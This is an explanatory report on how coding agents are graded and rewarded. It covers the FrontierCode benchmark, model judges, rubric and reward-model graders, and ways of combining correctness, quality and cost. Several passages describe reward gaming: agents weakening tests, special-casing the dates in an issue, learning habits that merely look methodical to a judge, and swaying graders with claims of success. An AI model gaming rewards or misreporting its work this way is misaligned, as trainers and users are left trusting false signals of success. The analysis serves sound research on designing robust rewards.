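According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 added a rule that allows legitimate internet use, such as reading documentation, but gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. The tasks build on public projects, so a solution may be easy to find online even though the rubrics are private. Each score is the average of five runs through an agent program such as Claude Code, Codex or Devin, using the reasoning setting that gave the model its best result. Picking the best setting tends to inflate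 scores slightly, especially for models with many settings.

In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced larger and more varied tasks, including security fixes and performance improvements. Compared with version 1.1, the tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files on average.

Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, which Cognition defines as meeting unstated conditions that an agent could infer from the request and the codebase. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. These criteria bring the benchmark closer to what the requester evidently wants, but the rubric's author must also decide where thoroughness ends and unnecessary editing begins. If the date library had a second function that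 accepted 30 February, a thoroughness criterion might require the agent to fix it while a strict limit on files might forbid that, and the agent would see neither criterion.

Cognition's reviewers also checked the human solutions more closely. The reference solution now differs from the project's own pull request in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version, and reviewers frequently found subtle cases the original code had missed. In one task, an AI agent found a security hole in the code the project had merged, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Agents clearly have to meet a higher standard than the projects applied when they merged the original code, though not every difference necessarily reflects a fault.

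Every model for which Cognition published both scores did worse on the new version:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
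| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Since then, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, the best result in its comparison.

The scores fell because the tasks changed, not because any model got worse. Version 2.0 separates these models better, with the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the table growing from 10.7 points to 27.8.

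Some of the fall is arithmetic. A patch has to clear every blocker, so adding blockers lowers scores even if the model is just as likely to clear each one. Suppose a model's score equals its pass rate, a typical task went from seven blockers to ten (43% more), and the model clears each one independently with the same probability. Opus 5.5 would then fall from 54.6% to about 42%, and SWE-2 from 50.0% to about 37%. Opus 5.5 actually scored 45.5%, slightly better than predicted, and SWE-2 scored 23.9%, much worse. GPT-6 Astra also did slightly better than predicted, and all the others did worse. Real blockers aren't independent or equally hard, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that something besides the number of blockers separates the top two models from the rest.

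The table can't show why the weaker models struggle, because Cognition changed the size of the tasks, the repositories, the kinds of work and the criteria all at once. The models might have trouble with large changes, unstated requirements or security. Finding out would require grading the same patches under the old and new criteria, or comparing results on old and new tasks of similar size.

Because SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, readers may suspect that its training prepared it unusually well for the kind of task in version 1.1. Its fall from third of the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0 would fit that explanation. It would fit equally well if SWE-2 were good at small changes and poor at large ones, and Kimi K3's score fell by slightly more. SWE-2's rank on version 1.1 is also uncertain. With 100 tasks, the choice of tasks alone can give a score near 50% a standard error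 of up to five points. Comparisons on the same tasks are usually more precise, but SWE-2's 2.4-point lead over Grok 4.7 could still be luck, although its 26-point fall almost certainly isn't.

### Private rubrics, local taste and a commercial author

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that they don't end up in training data the way SWE-bench Verified's tasks did. But OpenAI and Dan and colleagues found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they had access to its tests, and outsiders can't check FrontierCode in the same way. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode results but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so its listing isn't an independent check. Cognition could compromise by letting an outside auditor inspect a random sample of tasks in confidence, or by publishing old tasks when a new version replaces them.

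A second objection is that a rubric records one project's taste. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a critical commentary, says written criteria make a judgment more consistent and easier to trace, but no more objective. There were just over 20 developers for 36 repositories, so many rubrics probably reflect one person's views.

A written criterion removes the random variation in a maintainer's verdicts, but it also applies the maintainer's preference, however odd, to every attempt in the same way, so an agent can learn it. The harm is limited if the project guidelines given to the agent state the preference, because the agent is then rewarded for reading and following guidelines, which is useful in any codebase. If the preference is unstated, the agent is rewarded for guessing it. Training on many repositories also helps, since their peculiarities should partly cancel out.

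Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Devin and trains SWE-2, and its researchers have the final say on every task. Competitors' models take the top five places on version 2.0, ahead of SWE-2, so the scores don't look self-serving. But Cognition doesn't need its own model to rank first, because Devin can run other companies' models. Any bias is more likely to be in what the benchmark counts as good work. Cognition wants agents to take an informal request and finish the job without repeated corrections, which is how it hopes customers will use Devin. A developer who prefers an agent that stops and asks questions would write different tasks and criteria.

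### Forty hours per task

The strongest limit on using such rubrics in training is the time they take. Reviewing all 10,240 attempts in the training run by Zhang and colleagues would take about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. If the run used 512 tasks, the number in their audited training set, writing them to FrontierCode's standard would take at least 40 hours each, or 20,480 hours in total, about twelve times as long as the reviews.

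Forty hours is enough time for 240 ten-minute reviews, and a run of that size makes only about 20 attempts per task. Written criteria therefore take less time than human review only after about twelve such runs. This comparison slightly overstates the time rubrics take, because the 40 hours also cover creating the task and its reference solution, which a human reviewer would need too. A large company that trains many models could reach 240 attempts per task quickly. But the more often it reuses the same tasks, the more chances its models have to learn the peculiarities of those rubrics.

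Some parts of the grader cost much less because they don't need a maintainer. A trainer could run an agent's tests on the old code and automatically set rough size limits from the reference patch, though those limits may reject some good patches that are larger. The expensive part is finding out what a particular project's maintainers would object to. A trainer who can't pay people to write that down for thousands of tasks has to rely on a model, either to write the criteria or to judge the patches directly.

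## AI models as judges of code changes

Trainers use models as judges mainly because there are too many patches for people to read. In 2025, one of the first large training runs on real software bugs produced 819,200 patches. Tests can handle that volume, but they can't detect Patch B's reformatting or Patch E's second copy of the calendar rules, and for many projects, trainers can't get the tests to run. A language model can read any patch and assess its style, scope and design, but it's harder to establish whether that assessment is good enough to train on.

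### Rewarding resemblance to the merged patch

The 2025 run used neither tests nor a model judge. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, a project at Meta, rewarded patches for resembling the reference patch. They gathered about 11 million merged pull requests and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. The model read the issue and the full text of the relevant files, then wrote its edits in a single response. A response in the wrong format earned −1. Any other response earned a score from 0 to 1, which a standard Python function calculates like this:

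similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both patches

This worked well for such a crude measure. When the researchers supplied the files that needed editing, the trained model fixed 34.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt, compared with 29.6% for a version trained to imitate worked solutions. Partial credit was essential because the model almost never reproduced a patch exactly, so a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else kept the average reward near zero.

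But text similarity can rank patches in the wrong order. Suppose the date library merged Patch A. If we compare only the two lines that fix the bug, Patch D scores about 0.88 because its error has a different name. A copy of Patch A with `<` in place of `>` scores about 0.99, although it rejects nearly every real date and still accepts 30 February. If both were in the same group, training would favor the broken copy. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring different fixes that work equally well. Masud and colleagues recommend similarity only as a supplement when a project has usable tests.

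### Three kinds of model judge

A language model can recognize that Patch D does the same job as Patch A under another name. Trainers set up such judges in three main ways:

| Judge | What it reads | What it produces | How it learned to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | The task and the patch, sometimes also the reference patch or the agent's steps | A score, or a choice between attempts | No special training; it follows instructions |
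| Reward model | Often the whole rollout | A number, such as the probability that the patch passes the tests | From rollouts labeled with test results or preferences |
| Rubric-writing judge | The task and the codebase, then the patch | A verdict on each criterion and a weighted total | Often no special training; some learn from another model's rubrics |

A prompted judge is the easiest to set up, but it has to decide what matters and reach a verdict at the same time. A reward model's accuracy is limited by the quality of the labels it is trained on. Before grading, a rubric-writing judge explores the codebase and lists the requirements for a good patch, much as FrontierCode's maintainers do by hand.

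*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, Scale AI, 2026) compares several of these approaches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each repository without access to the hidden tests or the reference patch, then wrote 13 to 26 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. The criteria cover whether the edits are minimal, meet the issue's requirements, avoid tricks such as weakening tests, and should run without errors. GPT-5 then marked each criterion as passed or failed.

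The test of the judges used 16 attempts by a small Qwen model at each SWE-bench Verified task. Each method picked one attempt per task, and the table shows the share of picks that passed the hidden tests.

| How the attempt was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 47.6% |
| New tests written by Claude | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 49.6% |
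| GPT-5's direct verdict | 50.2% |
| Claude's rubric, graded by GPT-5 | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests themselves (the upper limit) | 65.6% |

The rubric did best, but this may be because it included what Claude had learned from the codebase, rather than because a list of criteria improves grading. GPT-5 based its direct verdict on the issue and the patch alone.

Among patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubrics, 54% of the failed criteria identified a plausible problem, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or wrong. GPT-5 both graded the patches and classified the failed criteria, so 54% may be too high. Human reference patches scored above 0.8 on average, but they lost points on criteria that prescribed where the edits should go. A model-written rubric can thus be too specific in the same way as a hidden test that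 requires a particular function name.

### A reward model trained on test results

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team trained a reward model to grade rollouts without running any code. They collected rollouts by Qwen and Claude models on public training tasks and labeled each one by whether its patch passed the fail-to-pass tests. The reward model reads the whole rollout and answers YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so an uncertain case might get 0.6.

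Because its labels come from tests, SWE-RM learns to predict test results, including any systematic errors in them. It has no direct way to learn when a maintainer would reject a patch that passes. But it can grade tasks that have no tests, and its scores can distinguish between attempts that all pass or all fail.

Shum and colleagues used SWE-RM as a reward to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The model scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified when the reward combined SWE-RM's score with test results, compared with 51.8% when the reward used tests alone. With SWE-RM's score alone, the agent improved quickly at first but leveled off, probably because some of the scores were wrong. On four other benchmarks, it performed about as well as the agent trained on tests alone.

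A reward model may also work less well on agents unlike those it learned from. SWE-RM raised the success rates of two Qwen3-Coder models by 10.4 and 7.6 points when it picked the best of 32 attempts. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on two newer models, where it beat a random choice by only about 3 points. Some of the difference is because it had only 8 attempts to choose from. The same problem could arise during training, as the agent changes.

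### Choosing between steps

The methods described so far give one grade to a finished patch or rollout, so training reinforces the dead ends in a successful attempt along with the useful steps. A judge that reads the steps could in principle identify which ones helped.

In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a prompted judge at ByteDance to choose an agent's steps while collecting training examples. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and the judge scores each on four handwritten criteria: whether it follows a recommended workflow, gains information, uses earlier findings and avoids needless errors. The agent carries out the highest-scoring action, and the process repeats until the rollout ends. The judge can also see the reference patch, which shows the change the agent should be working toward.

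The researchers trained the agent to imitate only rollouts that passed the tests. They therefore used the judge's scores to select the examples the agent saw, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

| Training examples | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 28.0% |
| Rollouts that passed the tests | 36.6% |
| Same, with the judge choosing among 3 actions per step | 39.3% |
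| Same, with the judge choosing among 5 actions per step | 42.6% |

With 500 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain from choosing among three actions could be luck, but the gain from choosing among five is more convincing. The resulting agent also took fewer steps, and avoidable errors, such as opening files that don't exist, occurred in 27.8% of its rollouts, down from 32.7%.

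A judge doesn't have to be a better programmer than the agent. In a second experiment, the agent solved 48.0% of the tasks before training, while the judge could solve only 43%. Having the judge choose among three actions still raised the agent to 50.6%, while filtering by tests alone lowered it to 46.8%. But the judge could see the reference patch, which makes a good step much easier to recognize, so this doesn't show that a weak judge could manage without one.

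*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from the phone maker vivo, replaces the handwritten criteria with a rubric for each issue. It uses one trained model to write the rubrics and another to grade with them. A rubric can specify which files and functions are relevant, what kind of edit to make, whether the agent should avoid repeating useless checks, and how many steps are reasonable. The grader learned from pairs of rollouts. In some pairs, one rollout passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both were plausible and an AI model preferred one under the rubric.

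Han and colleagues call the grader a process reward model, which usually means a model that scores each step. During reinforcement learning, though, it scores the whole rollout once, at the end. Adding this score to the test result raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 61.1% to 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified and a smaller one from 36.2% to 38.9%. Both also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue.

The grader scores individual steps only after training, when the agent proposes several actions and the grader picks one to carry out. This raised the larger model's result from 63.5% to 71.2%. Making several complete attempts and picking one gave 69.9% and took 64 minutes per issue instead of 37. The grader can evidently identify promising steps, but Han and colleagues didn't test whether rewarding those steps in training would help.

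### Predicting the result before the end

Yao and colleagues grade unfinished rollouts. They found that agents often correct small mistakes but rarely abandon a wrong theory about the cause of a bug. The first part of a rollout can therefore give a good idea of how it will end.

The Contextual Early Reward method starts with old rollouts whose test results are known. For each training task, GPT-5.6 Sol compares the successful rollouts with the failed ones and writes a rubric for distinguishing them by their opening steps. During training, the agent stops after 40 steps, and a judge scores the unfinished rollouts using the rubric. The system then computes advantages from these scores in the usual way. If all the openings look alike, the judge does not score the group, and the system samples another.

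A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 51.6% of held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on complete rollouts with test results. Training used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the work of preparing the rubrics. A version that used test results but trained only on the first 40 steps scored 49.8%, so shorter rollouts don't fully explain the higher score. The 1.9-point lead is small, though, and the published error margins don't include random variation between training runs.

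When two rollouts had different test results, the judge agreed with the tests only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a judge can still be useful if its errors are mostly random, and it provided a signal for more groups than the tests did. The tests provided no signal in the 34.3% of groups where every rollout got the same reward, while the judge left only 9.9% of groups unscored. Some disagreements may not be errors, since a rollout can start well and fail later. But the method still depends on tests, because writing the rubrics requires earlier test results on every training task.

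### Correcting one step with a hint

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more direct way to correct a single step. In one example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward.

Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates the model's next-token probabilities with the hint in context. Suppose the model chooses an unavailable tool 60% of the time and a suitable one 30% of the time without the hint, but 2% and 90% of the time with it. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint. This adjustment applies only to that turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole rollout.

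Cursor also used the method on coding style and on how the model communicates. A trainer could presumably use it on Patch B by inserting "Change only the files this task needs" at the turn where the agent ran a formatter on the whole library. A low reward for the whole rollout would also penalize everything else the agent did, including the correct fix.

The method can teach only what the model already does when given a hint. If the model would write the same poor design even with the hint, the two sets of probabilities barely differ and there's little to learn. The method also depends on finding the faulty turn and writing a good hint, and Cursor doesn't explain how it does this. It also doesn't give results with and without the method, so we don't know how much the method contributed to Composer 2.5.

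### Good steps and good-looking steps

The theoretical case for blaming individual steps is strong, but few of these experiments test it. Han and colleagues and Yao and colleagues give each rollout a single score in training, and Cursor gives no comparison. The best evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, whose judge chose step by step, but its choices were used for imitation and it had access to the reference patch.

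An agent trained with an AI judge may learn to look methodical. Huang and colleagues' criteria favor writing a script that reproduces the bug, and the share of rollouts that did so rose from 6.6% to 9.8%. They counted these scripts by searching for keywords, which can't show whether the agent learned anything from them. Their judge also preferred viewing the first 400 lines of a file to viewing the first 200. That often saves a step, but an agent that always does it could read a lot of lines it doesn't need.

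An agent whose reward depends on such habits could run a test script and ignore its output. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by discarding every rollout that failed the tests. Yao and colleagues have less protection, because neither the final patch nor its test result affects the reward during training. Their agent still improved on real tests, but it trained on only 250 tasks at a time, and a longer run would give it more chances to learn which habits the judge rewards.

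Grading the steps may also favor the judge's own way of working. A maintainer reading Patch A doesn't care whether its author reproduced the bug first or spotted the missing check immediately. A criterion that requires a reproduction script would penalize the quicker author for an identical patch.

### How to test a judge

Most published evaluations of these judges measure how well they predict hidden test results. That is reasonable if the judge is meant to replace the tests, but not if it is meant to find problems they miss. A judge that matched the tests perfectly would have approved every passing patch in METR's study, but maintainers rejected about 60% of those patches. The small experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which a model guessed which of two fixes maintainers had merged, comes closer to measuring what a trainer needs to know. A better evaluation would have the judge and several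 maintainers grade the same patches independently, then check whether the judge agrees with the maintainers as often as they agree with each other.

Researchers commonly use three measures to evaluate a judge, whether the correct verdicts come from tests or from people. The first is how often the attempt a judge picks as the best of several at a task is good, as in Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison. The second is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5. The third is calibration, which is how closely the scores match the fraction of rollouts that are good. For example, if a judge is well calibrated, about 70% of the rollouts it scores at 0.7 are good.

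Shum and colleagues found that a reward model can be good at choosing among an agent's attempts but bad for training the agent. Two early reward models improved an agent's results by almost the same amount when they chose among its attempts (4.7 and 4.5 points). When their scores were used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The model that caused the collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower and about three times the calibration error. It often gave high scores to failed attempts and low scores to successful ones. These errors matter little when only the top-scoring attempt is used, but training uses the score of every attempt.

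AUC and calibration can mislead too. Suppose an agent makes the same number of attempts at easy tasks, where 90% succeed, and hard tasks, where 10% succeed. A judge that scores every attempt at an easy task 0.9 and every attempt at a hard task 0.1 is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.90. But it would be useless in training, because all attempts at a task get the same score. Asking it to pick the best attempt at each task would expose the problem, because its picks would be no better than random.

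Conversely, a judge that scores every attempt 0.2 too high is badly calibrated but does no harm in training. Yao and colleagues defend their judge on these grounds, since it has to be right only about the differences between attempts at the same task. The most informative measure for training is therefore how well a judge ranks and spaces all the attempts at one task. Ties matter here too, because they leave attempts unranked. Yao and colleagues found that when one agent's attempts were scored with rubrics of the kind Raghavendra and colleagues use, two or more attempts tied for the top score in 88.8% of tasks.

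### Biases

A model judge might prefer its own output, or work much like it, even when a person has done better. This bias would make it a poor choice for deciding whether an agent's patch is better than a maintainer's. The bias would matter because models' work can still fall short of people's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for Epoch's employees. The result doesn't directly concern code, since such tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

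As with the influences on merge decisions, a judge's bias toward the agent's work in general would cancel out within a training group, but a bias toward particular habits wouldn't. If the judge favors the long comments or extra helper functions that the agent tends to write, the attempts with the most of them score highest, and training makes them more common.

The agent's account of its work can also influence a judge. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier evidence that an agent's written reasoning can sway a grader too much, so they show the judge only the task, the rubric and the final patch. SWE-RM reads the whole rollout, including any claims the agent makes about its success. Hiding the rollout removes that influence but also hides useful evidence, such as a failed test that the agent ignored.

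Some of a judge's errors depend on who wrote its guidance. Yao and colleagues gave judges lessons drawn from another model's past rollouts. Lessons from a stronger model helped a judge choose slightly better attempts, but lessons from a weaker model made a stronger judge's choices 5 to 7 points worse.

Using a judge from a different developer should reduce any self-preference, though models trained on similar code may favor the same kinds of patches. A trainer can check for this by having maintainers compare pairs of attempts at the same task, especially pairs where the judge strongly favors the longer or more elaborate patch.

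## Combining correctness, quality and cost in one reward

Tests, written criteria and model judges can each grade a patch separately, but the training algorithm needs one number per rollout. Whoever combines the grades has to decide on tradeoffs, such as how much tidiness should count as much as a working fix, or how much extra checking a slightly better chance of success justifies. Training pushes the agent toward any tradeoff that raises the total, including ones nobody intended to reward.

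### Three rules

Let T be 1 if a patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q be a quality score between 0 and 1. The simplest rule ignores quality:

tests only: R = T

A weighted sum adds the two. The weight on correctness, w, is between 0 and 1:

weighted sum: R = w × T + (1 − w) × Q

A gate gives credit for quality only if the patch is acceptable in the first place:

gate: R = 0 if the patch fails any blocker, and R = Q otherwise

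Lu and colleagues introduced FrontierCode with a gate, and Cognition kept the gate in version 2.0. Masud and colleagues found that weighted sums are common in research on software tasks. PPO-Coder, for example, adds test results to two measures of how closely a program's structure matches a reference solution.

If the reward is a sum, a wrong patch keeps its quality points and can earn more than a correct one. Suppose w is 0.4 and a judge scores only how tidy each patch looks. Patch C, which recognizes only the two dates in the issue, is short and neat, so it gets 0.9. A correct but messy fix gets 0.2. Patch C then earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while the correct fix earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

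A wrong patch outscores a right one whenever its lead in quality is greater than w ÷ (1 − w). Since quality scores can't differ by more than 1, this is impossible when w is at least 0.5. That looks like an easy solution, but the algorithm compares each patch with the group's average, and a wrong patch can beat the average without beating the correct patch. Here is a group graded with equal weights:

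| Attempt | T | Q | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but messy | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | +0.29 |
| Patch C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.14 |
| Wrong and messy | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Wrong and messy | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.21 |

Training reinforces Patch C about half as strongly as the correct fix. If none of the attempts were correct, Patch C would be the best in the group. Groups with no correct attempts are most common on hard tasks.

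The same choice arises when the second goal is speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares several rewards for writing fast programs, including a weighted sum of correctness and speed. Under the sum, an incorrect program can still earn credit for speed, even if it is fast only because it returns immediately without doing any work. The gated versions give every incorrect program −1, regardless of its speed.

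A gate has a weakness of its own. In the table above, it would give the correct but messy patch only 0.2, so the reward would hardly distinguish between fixing the bug and not fixing it. One remedy is to give full credit for correctness and put the gate only on the extras. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for a search agent, which answers questions by looking things up. It replaced a plain sum:

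R = F + F × sigmoid(F) × (sum of the auxiliary rewards)

F measures how well the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and the sigmoid is a function that rises smoothly with F. The auxiliary rewards, which cover matters such as cost and redundant searches, are multiplied by 0 when F is 0, by 0.31 when F is 0.5, and by 0.73 when F is 1. This gradual scaling suits answers that can be partly right. It is harder to apply to patches, because a patch that passes nine out of ten hidden tests may be nearly finished or may not solve the main problem.

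Masud and colleagues also advise against sums that let other scores make up for failed tests. Partial credit can still help, because a gate gives zero to every attempt at a task the agent can't yet solve, so the agent learns nothing from that task. But partial credit should go to progress toward a fix, such as finding the right function, and not to tidiness, which doesn't bring a wrong patch any closer to working.

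### The four date patches

Patch A is the clean fix, Patch B adds unrelated reformatting, Patch C handles only the two dates in the issue, and Patch D names its error something other than `InvalidDate`. The table below shows their grades under three methods. The first uses the weak hidden test, which checks only those two dates and requires the name `InvalidDate`. The other two use a gate with a sound test, which Patch C fails and Patch D passes. The quality scores are invented. Patch B loses 0.3 for the reformatting, and Patch D loses 0.1 because the maintainer slightly prefers `InvalidDate`.

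| Patch | Weak tests | Advantage | Gate | Advantage | Gate with scope as a blocker | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.35 | 1 | +0.525 |
| B | 1 | +0.25 | 0.7 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.475 |
| C | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.475 |
| D | 0 | −0.75 | 0.9 | +0.25 | 0.9 | +0.425 |

With weak tests, training reinforces special-casing exactly as much as a real fix. The only patch it discourages is Patch D, which is valid.

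The gate ranks the patches correctly, largely because it uses a better test. A sound test with no quality score would give 1, 1, 0 and 1, which already singles out Patch C. The quality score then separates Patch A from Patch B. If the trainer had kept the weak test as a blocker, adding a quality score would have left the worst errors in place. Patch D would still get zero, while Patch C would pass and receive whatever score the quality judge gave it. With a quality score of 0.6, Patch C would have an advantage of +0.025, so training would still slightly encourage it.

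As with maintainers' progress scores, Patch B's small positive advantage turns negative as the agent improves. If the other three attempts were all as good as Patch A, Patch B's advantage would be −0.225.

Making scope a blocker removes that flexibility. Training then penalizes Patch B as heavily as Patch C, including the steps in Patch B's rollout that correctly found the fault. On a harder task, the agent could learn nothing at all. For example, if two attempts resemble Patch B and two resemble Patch C, all four score zero. If scope were an ordinary criterion, the two correct fixes would get +0.35 and the other two −0.35.

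A trainer who wants to discourage stray edits can penalize them more heavily. If Patch B scored 0.3 instead of 0.7, its advantage would be −0.25 and Patch C's would be −0.55, so training would discourage both patches, but Patch B less because it fixes the bug. A fault that would stop a merge doesn't have to be a blocker in the reward, because a maintainer has to decide whether to accept a patch, while the trainer also cares which of two unacceptable patches is closer to a good one.

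### When a slip in style counts as much as failure

When the reward includes quality, attempts that all fix the bug usually get slightly different scores. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation magnifies these small differences, so Cursor left out the division when training its Composer 2 model.

Two groups of four patches are enough to check the arithmetic. One correct patch in the first group loses 0.02 for style, and one patch in the second group fails completely.

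| Rewards | Advantages before division | Standard deviation | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | +0.005 (three times), −0.015 | 0.0087 | +0.58 (three times), −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.25 (three times), −0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 (three times), −1.73 |

Before division, failure costs 50 times as much as the slip in style. Afterward, they cost the same. In fact, the size of the lost reward cancels out completely. Whenever one attempt in a group of n scores below the rest and the others tie, division gives:

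advantage of the lower attempt = −√(n − 1)

advantage of each other attempt = 1 ÷ √(n − 1)

In a group of 16, the lower attempt gets −3.87 whether it lost 0.02 or the whole reward. The penalty for a single lower attempt grows with the size of the group.

The division does much less damage when rewards are only pass or fail. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with large groups, GRPO then maximizes (2/π) × arcsin(√p) instead of the success probability p. This quantity rises whenever p rises, so training still favors success, though it gives different weights to easy, medium and hard tasks. The division does more damage when the reward also includes a second, smaller term, because it can then erase the difference in importance between the two terms.

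Small differences are also the most likely to be noise. If a model judge's scores vary randomly by 0.02, the first group above might contain four equally good patches. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the minimum noise in the normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. The second group has 2,500 times the variance of the first. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect with finely graded but noisy rewards from a model of people's preferences. Leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the answers, but it made little difference with clean pass-or-fail rewards.

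But leaving out the division can also go wrong. *GDPO* (2026) describes training small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of the outputs had the right format. Without the division, that figure averaged 0% over five runs, because the model never improved on the format reward. The paper's own method, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them, reached 81%.

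Separate normalization would be risky for a coding agent's style score, though. In a group where every patch is correct, the correctness rewards are equal and contribute nothing, so a single patch with a style penalty of 0.02 would again get −1.73, multiplied by the style weight. Cursor's choice not to divide by the standard deviation seems better for this purpose, but it requires the trainer to set the weights more carefully. Without division, a style penalty of 0.02 has 2% of the effect of failure. If that is too little for the agent to learn the style, the trainer has to raise the penalty and accept that it will sometimes outweigh other things.

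### How length affects training before anyone penalizes it

Original GRPO also divides each rollout's update by the number of tokens in the rollout, so each token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed attempt of 1,000. Cursor removed this division as well, because it biases the length of the model's outputs.

Removing it leaves long rollouts with more influence on the update, simply because they contain more tokens. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports using a length-weighted baseline, in which longer rollouts count for more in the average, and says it made training considerably more stable. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 1,000 tokens and another fails in 3,000. The plain average reward is 0.5, but the length-weighted average is 0.25:

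| Attempt | Advantage with plain average | Times tokens | Advantage with weighted average | Times tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 1,000 tokens | +0.5 | +500 | +0.75 | +750 |
| Failure, 3,000 tokens | −0.5 | −1,500 | −0.25 | −750 |

With the plain average, the long failure dominates the update. With the weighted average, the two totals balance.

Neither correction penalizes effort. If the reward depends only on success, another round of checking is worthwhile however small its chance of helping. Cognition saw this in the preview of its SWE-1.6 model in March 2026. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reported a score 11% above the previous model's on SWE-Bench Pro, but also that the new model overthought problems, reasoned in loops, checked its own work excessively and took many turns. It often ran tools one after another when it could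 have run them in parallel.

### Cursor's curved penalty

Cursor discourages wasted effort in Composer 2 with this penalty:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x is the effort in a rollout. It combines the tokens the model spends on thinking, calling tools and writing its final message, the tokens the tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, each with its own weight. The settings k and q determine the shape of the curve. If q is 0, the penalty is just x, a straight line. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, it becomes 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1), which gives:

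| Effort | Penalty | Price of a little more effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.25 |

The penalty rises by 2 over the first 3 units of effort, by another 2 over the next 5, and by another 2 over the next 7. The last column is the slope of the curve, (1 + kx)^(−q). The penalty's scale is arbitrary, and a trainer would multiply the penalty by a small number before subtracting it from a success reward of 1.

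The curve matters because the algorithm compares attempts at the same task. On an easy task, the penalty for an effort of 8 is larger by 2 than the penalty for an effort of 3. On a long task, the penalty for an effort of 108 is larger by only about 0.5 than the penalty for 103, for the same difference in effort. Cursor reasons that developers notice every extra step when a request is simple, but not when the agent needs hundreds of tool calls anyway. It found that the penalty led the model to adopt some efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. This makes sense, since x counts turns as well as calls, and parallel calls save turns.

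### SWE-2 and the price of success

Cognition used a straight line for SWE-2, released in September 2026:

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, C is the rollout's cost, and λ (lambda) is the price that training puts on cost. Suppose the agent could spend a little more on a task. The expected reward rises only if:

increase in the chance of success > λ × increase in cost

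If λ is 0.05 per dollar, spending another dollar on investigation increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. This values a success at 1 ÷ λ, or $20.

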